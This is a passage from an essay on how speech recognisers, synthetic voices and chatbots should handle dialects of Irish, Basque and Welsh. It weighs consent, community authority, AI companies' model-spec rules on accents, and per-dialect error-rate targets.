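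A company could have its chatbot use only the standard variety, but then speakers who want an answer in their own variety can't get one. Smith and colleagues conclude that no default is correct for a general chatbot. Speakers may not want the machine to sound like them. Smith and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AAVE speakers preferred chatbots that used mainstream English to ones that used AAVE. The study also found problems with the models' AAVE, so speakers might have liked a better imitation more, or found it more intrusive.

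The objection applies only partly to Irish, Welsh or Basque. Reviving these languages depends on outsiders learning them, and teachers have encouraged Irish students to pass as Gaeltacht locals, the goal that Muiris rejected. Smith and colleagues base their argument mainly on English and accept that communities trying to revive a language may relate to standards differently.

The concerns about consent and profit do carry over. ABAIR had the family's support when it recreated the voice of a Kerry man who had died. A company that cloned a Gaeltacht speaker from old radio programmes and sold the voice would be taking something from the family and the community, even if every sound were right.

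Developers can let users choose a dialect voice instead of having the machine imitate their speech unasked. A voice that always speaks Waterford Irish, recorded by a named woman who agreed to it, isn't passed off as anyone else's. If the voice instead switched to the caller's dialect after a few words, it would be more likely to sound like mockery, especially if it got something wrong. People switch dialects to show that they belong to the same group, but Smith and colleagues point out that an AI system has no such social identity.

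### Three people who use Irish

The four answers can be tested on a Gaeltacht child dictating homework, a city learner who wants to pronounce a word, and a caller to a public service. A developer has to choose separately what speech the machine should understand, produce and correct users towards. The choices below seem best for Irish.

| User | Understand | Produce | Correct towards |
|---|---|---|---|
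| Gaeltacht child | All current speech, with extra recordings of the child's dialect | The child's own words in standard spelling | The standard, as suggestions, with dialect words accepted |
| City learner | All current speech, including learners' | A traditional dialect that the learner chooses | Any traditional dialect |
| Caller | All current speech | A regional voice that the caller chooses, with standard official terms | Nothing |

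Suppose the child lives in Donegal and says "ag toiseacht" for "starting", where the standard has "ag tosú". Software trained only on standard text read aloud would probably do badly, as ABAIR's did without Ulster recordings. Recordings of the oldest traditional speakers would help, but the child may pronounce "rothar" and "rothair" alike, so the software also needs recordings of young people. Ideally the software would learn from the child's own variety, but there aren't enough recordings of it, so a broad collection with extra Ulster speech is the closest substitute for now.

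How the program should write the child's words is a separate question. A teacher will usually expect standard spelling, but if the program replaced "toiseacht" with "tosú", the homework would contain a word the child didn't say. If it underlined "toiseacht" as a mistake, the child might conclude that the family's Irish was wrong. "Rachann" is a harder case, because the child may hear it from friends every day. A program that followed all current speech would leave it alone, while one that followed the standard would suggest "téann". Suggesting "téann" makes sense in schoolwork, where pupils have to learn the written standard, as long as the child can turn it down. In a message to a friend, the program should leave "rachann" as it is.

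The city learner could be Sean, another of Pujolar's sketches. Sean lives in Dublin, and his mother's parents spoke Irish. He learned it mainly in an adult school and speaks it in clubs and at gatherings, but he doesn't speak any of the dialects. Suppose he asks an app how to pronounce "cnoc" ("hill"). The written standard covers spelling but not pronunciation. A traditional speaker from Munster would say something like "knuk" and one from Ulster "kruk", while people in Conamara, in Connacht, use both. The app could play each version and name its region, and Sean might choose the one closest to his grandparents' speech.

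The other targets serve Sean less well. A voice that averaged all current speakers might merge "rothar" and "rothair", and a voice that copied Sean would repeat the pronunciation he wanted to check. The app still needs learners' recordings to understand his attempts. When it corrects him, it should accept any of the three dialects and point out sounds that change the meaning, but not criticise every sign of a Dublin accent. If he agreed with Muiris and didn't want to sound like someone from the Gaeltacht, the app could also offer the voice of a skilled new speaker, labelled as such so that he didn't mistake current usage for a traditional dialect.

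The phone service has to understand both a pensioner in Kerry and someone like Sean, since either may call. It should repeat the date or amount it understood so that the caller can confirm it. It should not correct the caller's grammar, because people don't call the service to improve their language.

The system can use the standard's names for forms and benefits, which callers will see in letters, but the standard can't supply an accent. A single traditional voice would please callers from one region but not the others, as the Munster pupils' low ranking of Ulster Irish suggests. Matching each caller's dialect automatically could come across as mimicry, and software still often misidentifies Irish dialects. A service could avoid both problems by asking callers once which voice they prefer and remembering the answer.

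A Basque phone service could reasonably start in Batua, which people speak as well as write. It would still need to understand a caller from Biscay who says "berbie" for "word", and it could offer a Western voice to anyone who finds Batua hard to follow.

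## Who should decide?

A Basque phone service may be right to start in Batua, but that doesn't settle who may make that choice for its callers. A company can impose a good norm without any authority. Whisper's Māori transcripts impressed the Waikato researchers, but Te Hiku's team still asked who had given OpenAI the right to build the system. A body with the authority to choose can also choose badly. The education specialists behind Cymraeg Byw had a proper role in deciding what Welsh schools taught, yet the form they designed never caught on outside the classroom. A legitimate body that has chosen badly should revise its choice, while a company without authority needs speakers' agreement, even if its model's speech doesn't change.

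### Haugen's four steps, applied to a model

Haugen's steps were selection, codification, elaboration and acceptance. Developers select a norm when they collect recordings and filter web pages. They codify it when they write transcription rules and scoring references, because these determine which forms count as errors. Elaborating Batua took years of work in schools, broadcasting and government. With a language model, elaboration happens on the day of release, because the model can write a contract, a poem or a child's homework in whatever form it has learned. Developers can do all of this without speakers accepting the norm.

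The comparison is loosest for codification. Haugen's codifiers wrote rules that anyone could look up, and they tried to limit variation. A model's norm is a set of probabilities, so it can write "Dw i" in one sentence and "Rydw i" in the next, and the proportions can change with each version. Before critics can dispute a model's norm, they have to work it out by counting forms in its output, which they don't have to do with an academy's written rules.

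Whether developers skip acceptance is also debatable. People choose to use the products, and if that choice isn't entirely free, neither was that of Basque speakers, who accepted Batua partly because it helped them at school and at work. But use is weak evidence of acceptance. The Norwegian pupils who dictated in Kristiansand speech needed to finish their schoolwork, and may have thought no better of that dialect afterwards.

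Refusal also has less effect on a machine's norm. Course writers could abandon Cymraeg Byw, but a model keeps producing its norm even if few people like it, and the text can end up in the next model's training data. Speakers who reject the norm in their own speech can't stop it from circulating.

### Four claimants

| Claimant | Source of authority | What it controls | What it doesn't control |
|---|---|---|---|
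| Academies and governments | Law, public appointment, expertise | Official spelling and terms, schools, public contracts and grants | What a private company trains on |
| Speaker communities | They speak the language and live with the results | Their own recordings, and consent to new ones | Copies that companies already have |
| Developers | Ownership of the product, technical knowledge | Data, scoring, default settings, releases | Whether people take up the speech |
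| Individual users | Their right to decide how they speak | Settings, corrections, choice of product | Which options exist |

Language academies have narrow formal authority. The 1979 Statute of Autonomy for the Basque provinces of Spain names Euskaltzaindia as the official consultative body on Basque, which entitles it to advise but gives it no power over a company in California. The officials who revise the Irish written standard likewise have no mandate to decide how a synthetic voice should pronounce "dúnfaidh".

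In 2019 the Real Academia Española, the Spanish language academy, announced a project called LEIA with the telecoms company Telefónica. Amazon, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter agreed to use the academy's dictionary, grammar and spelling rules in products such as voice assistants. The academy wanted machines to use good Spanish and to help people use correct Spanish. The second aim is riskier for dialects, because a program that corrects people as they type spreads a norm much faster than a dictionary does. Academies for smaller languages may find it harder to get such promises, since a company can reach hundreds of millions of customers in Spanish and only about a million in Basque.

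People far from the centre have good reason to distrust a language academy, because its usual work is to defend a standard. But an academy has procedures that outsiders can use. The congress at Arantzazu amended Mitxelena's proposal before accepting it, whereas companies hold no comparable meeting before releasing a model.

An official body can also support more than one form. Foras na Gaeilge, which promotes Irish on both sides of the border, runs a dictionary website where users can hear words in Ulster, Connacht and Munster pronunciations. The Welsh Language Commissioner likewise asks for varied registers in training data. Governments have the most control over the products they pay for, as the Welsh contract for northern and southern children's voices shows.

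### Working on a community's own terms

Steven Bird, a linguist and computer scientist who works with Aboriginal communities in northern Australia, has argued that technologists should start from what communities want. In *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology* (2020), Bird criticised researchers who treat Indigenous languages as data ready to collect. These researchers risk bypassing the people with authority over local knowledge, and so repeating the treatment that endangered the languages.

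In *Local Languages, Third Spaces, and other High-Resource Scenarios* (2022), Bird argued against ranking languages by how much data they have, which treats every small language as an unfinished version of English that needs the same tools. Bird separates standardised languages from local ones, which people may use face to face while dealing with institutions in a bigger language. Their speakers may have little use for a program that writes official letters in their local language. A team should therefore find out whether a community wants a speech recogniser or a synthetic voice, and what for, before it collects any data.

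Irish, Basque and Welsh have schools, ministries and written standards, so Bird's doubts about the tools apply less to them. Some speakers have asked for those tools, as parents did with ABAIR's voices. But the dialect of An Rinn fits Bird's description of a local language better than standard Irish does. The argument about authority still applies to all of them, because a ministry's interest in a language isn't permission from the people whose voices a developer wants to use.

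This way of working is slow. *Centering the Speech Community* (2024), by Bird and Dean Yibarbuk, draws on five years of collaboration in one remote community. A company that releases a model in 100 languages can't do that for each one. It could reasonably work with existing local organisations and be more modest about which languages it claims to serve well.

### Who speaks for a divided community?

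Asking "the community" assumes that someone can answer for it. If everyone who reported speaking Irish in the 2022 census could vote on how an Irish-language voice should sound, people who don't speak it daily outside education would outnumber those who do by about 25 to one. Most of these daily speakers live outside the Gaeltacht, so they would outnumber Gaeltacht speakers in a vote limited to daily speakers and have no say in a vote limited to the Gaeltacht.

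None of these groups is obviously the right one to decide, and organisations that claim to represent the language usually choose one without saying so. Te Hiku is clearer than most about whom it represents, because it answers to five named tribes, but most of their members live outside the Far North, the region whose speech it puts first.

One way to address the problem is to ask who bears the consequences of a decision. People in Donegal have the strongest claim over a voice that developers present as Donegal Irish, while a learner in Dublin has an equal claim to a recogniser that understands Dublin learners. A project can also avoid many disputes by offering more than one voice. A Munster speaker loses little when ABAIR adds an Ulster voice, as long as this doesn't use up the money for a Munster one.

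Some choices do exclude others, such as where to record next and which voice a phone line uses before the caller has chosen. In those cases, one vote per person favours the largest group, while one vote per region gives small regions extra weight. A veto for every group protects minorities but can stop a project. The community's organisations should choose the voting rule before they know which dialect it would favour, because afterwards each side will prefer the rule that suits it.

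### What AI companies' rules say

Developers have the weakest claim to authority over a language, but they have the most control over what models say in it. Their best argument is that somebody has to set a default, and that for many small languages nobody else is building anything. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes the company's goal as AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, and its successive versions show how much the company invites people to shape its approach to accent and dialect.

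OpenAI (2024) meant the first draft of its Model Spec, from May 2024, partly as guidelines for researchers and data labellers. A rule in the Spec can therefore affect a reward model through the labellers who compare answers. None of the draft's default behaviours that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through in *On OpenAI's Model Spec* concerned accent, dialect or the language of the reply.

By October 2025, the Spec had a section on accents. OpenAI (2025) wanted its voice models to speak in all types of accents without exaggeration or stereotypes, and to change accent mid-conversation only if the user explicitly asked. In one example, a user asks for an explanation of cloud computing in a Mexican accent, and the model should neither refuse nor use a tortilla factory in its explanation. In another, a user asks about Mount Everest, and the model should not switch to a Nepalese accent.

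The ban on unrequested changes suits people who would hear an imitation of their dialect as mockery. But under the section, the model should also change only what the user asked it to and leave vocabulary and content alone. That prevents caricature when someone wants English in an Italian accent. Irish dialects, though, differ in words as well as sounds. A model that followed the rule literally would say the standard "ag tosú" in a Donegal accent, where someone from Donegal might say "ag toiseacht". The user would have to know to ask for the dialect and not just the accent. The rule also gives a lot of influence to whoever picked the starting voice, because that accent stays until the user objects.

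For written answers, the same version called for "correct spelling, grammar, and punctuation" and a professional tone. Users should be able to show an answer to a coworker, teacher or doctor. The guideline doesn't define "correct", so a labeller could easily mark "he running", which is grammatical in AAVE, as a mistake. Teachers and doctors usually write in standard English, so a model that follows the advice on tone will tend to do the same.

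Both instructions were guidelines, the weakest kind of rule, so a user's own style could override them. In one example, a user types "yooooooooo" and the right reply is equally casual. In principle a model could pick up a writer's dialect in the same way, but in the study that Smith and colleagues cite, ChatGPT's answers kept few of the dialect features in users' messages.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, which it lists in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company retired most of its detailed style guidance so that style could adapt to what people prefer. It also added defaults on following relevant social norms and guidance on learning people's preferences from earlier conversations.

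These changes could work for or against a dialect. A Munster speaker whose earlier messages contain Munster words might get them in replies without asking. But the social norm for a job application may be the standard language, and a model might apply it to someone who had deliberately departed from it. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, summarises the advice on context as adjusting to the user without overgeneralising. By that advice, a model shouldn't put "rachann" in someone's school essay just because they used it in a message to a friend.

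Where OpenAI doesn't specify which form of a language to use, its models' output depends on the training data and the labellers' habits, so fewer style rules don't make a model more neutral. Written rules are also an uncertain guide to how a model will behave. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and concludes that only use will show how well they follow it.

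The instructions Anthropic published for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 told it to answer people in the language they used or requested. This rule fails if the model does not recognise the language, and an earlier Claude model did not recognise a greeting in a Basque dialect.

### Who can overrule whom

OpenAI also ranks the instructions its models receive. Its *Model Release Notes* give the order set in September 2025 as Root, System, Developer, User, Guideline. Root rules come from the Spec, and nobody can override them in a conversation. A developer here is a company that builds a product on OpenAI's model. Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts and found this hierarchy essentially unchanged in October 2026.

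Suppose a company builds an Irish homework app on an OpenAI model and instructs it to use Munster forms. If a pupil in Donegal asks for Ulster Irish, the company's instruction comes first. In the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) said it gave developers such latitude because it trusted that those who restricted their users too much would be "less competitive in an open market". That may be true of English writing tools, but the pupil in Donegal may have only one Irish homework app and no competitor to switch to.

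Academies and speaker communities have no place in the ranking. They can build their own product, persuade a company that builds one, or respond when OpenAI asks the public for its views. OpenAI revised several passages in September 2025 after what it called a collective alignment process. But general consultations are a poor way to hear from speakers of a small language. In a random sample of a million people worldwide, about nine would speak Irish daily outside education.

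Users rank below developers, and their settings are also limited. By January 2026 people could choose a base style and tone for ChatGPT and adjust its warmth and use of emoji. A menu of dialects would help Irish and Welsh speakers more, but companies tend to offer what many people choose. The Munster pupils ranked Ulster Irish last, so a company that followed their preferences might drop its Ulster voice, even though no pupil had wanted to deny it to anybody. Beginners also can't make an informed choice between dialects they can't yet tell apart.

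User settings still matter because only they let people make choices about their own speech without anyone else's agreement. Someone like Muiris, who didn't want to sound like a Gaeltacht local, can choose differently from most of his fellow speakers. For minorities to have this choice, a public body or funder has to guarantee that the less popular options exist.

### Dividing the decisions

No claimant has both the authority and the control to decide everything. The claimants can divide the decisions, because understanding people, speaking to them and correcting them have different consequences.

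A sensible default for speech recognition is to cover everyone who uses the language. Recording one group seldom harms another, and in ABAIR's 2023 experiment, extra Ulster speech helped Munster speakers too. Developers can therefore take responsibility for wide coverage without asking a community to choose between its members. They still need permission for the recordings, because some communities may not want a particular company to understand them. A good recogniser also makes it easier to monitor people's conversations, which is one reason Te Hiku bans surveillance.

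Developers need the consent of the person a synthetic voice is based on. If they present it as the voice of a place, people from that place should also hear it before release and be able to object to the label. Keegan's plan to make the speaker's tribes guardians of a Māori voice goes further. However, a speaker who changes their mind can withdraw only from the next version, not from copies people have already downloaded. Withdrawing would be harder still for one of the 202 volunteers behind Lane's Irish voice, since the developer would have to retrain the voice without that person's clips.

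Developers should publish the linguistic target before they test the system. One page would be enough to list the speech the system should understand, the forms it should produce, the changes it should suggest, the transcripts used for scoring, and who chose them. This takes little work, which matters for a small unit like Bangor's. It would also reveal gaps early, such as the missing instructions on region and formality in Drayson's Welsh translations. A company could still write a vague target, so a public buyer or funder should be able to reject one.

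Error rates for each dialect would show whether a developer had met the target, but someone has to decide what counts as good enough. For the team with ABAIR's small balanced set and money for 30 more hours, one possible rule is that the error rate may not rise for any dialect. Another is that the gap in error rates between the best- and worst-served dialects may not grow.

| Next 30 hours | Change for Ulster speakers | Gap before and after, in points | No dialect gets worse | Gap doesn't grow |
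|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulster | 37.4 to 31.0 | 6.7 to 5.2 | Pass | Pass |
| Connacht | 37.4 to 34.9 | 6.7 to 8.6 | Pass | Fail |
| Munster | 37.4 to 34.5 | 6.7 to 10.9 | Pass | Fail |

The first rule permits all three choices, while the second permits only Ulster recordings. The second would also, perversely, block a Munster recording project that helped Ulster speakers. It would be reasonable to use the first rule for releases, since a release that helps everyone shouldn't have to wait, and the second for spending public money, since a funder has a duty to the people it has served worst.

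Either rule needs enough test speech. ABAIR's test set had about 50 minutes per dialect, or roughly 7,500 words at 150 words a minute. At an error rate of 28 per cent, the margin of uncertainty is about one percentage point either way, and larger in practice because errors cluster by speaker. Testing the old and new systems on the same recordings would help, but a half-point rise in the error rate still shouldn't stop a release by itself.

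Error rates can also miss the failure that matters most to a community, as they did with the update that Te Hiku held back. So speakers should draw up a short list of dialect words that every release has to get right. For Irish, the list might include "toiseacht" and "chuile", with speakers from Ulster and Connacht recording them in ordinary sentences.

Communities also need the right to revise the target, because languages change and first choices are often wrong. The Irish parliamentary commission announces its reviews of the written standard. A developer could follow that example by setting a review date, publishing objections with its answers and budgeting for retraining. Developers can't recall models that people have already downloaded, so they should record each version's target in its files. Then anyone who finds an old copy can see whose speech it was built to follow.

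Speakers can enforce these procedures only where they or their governments control something a company needs. A ministry can write them into a contract, and a broadcaster can make them a condition for using its archive. A company that needs neither public money nor new recordings can ignore them, and it may already have enough data in the language from the web.
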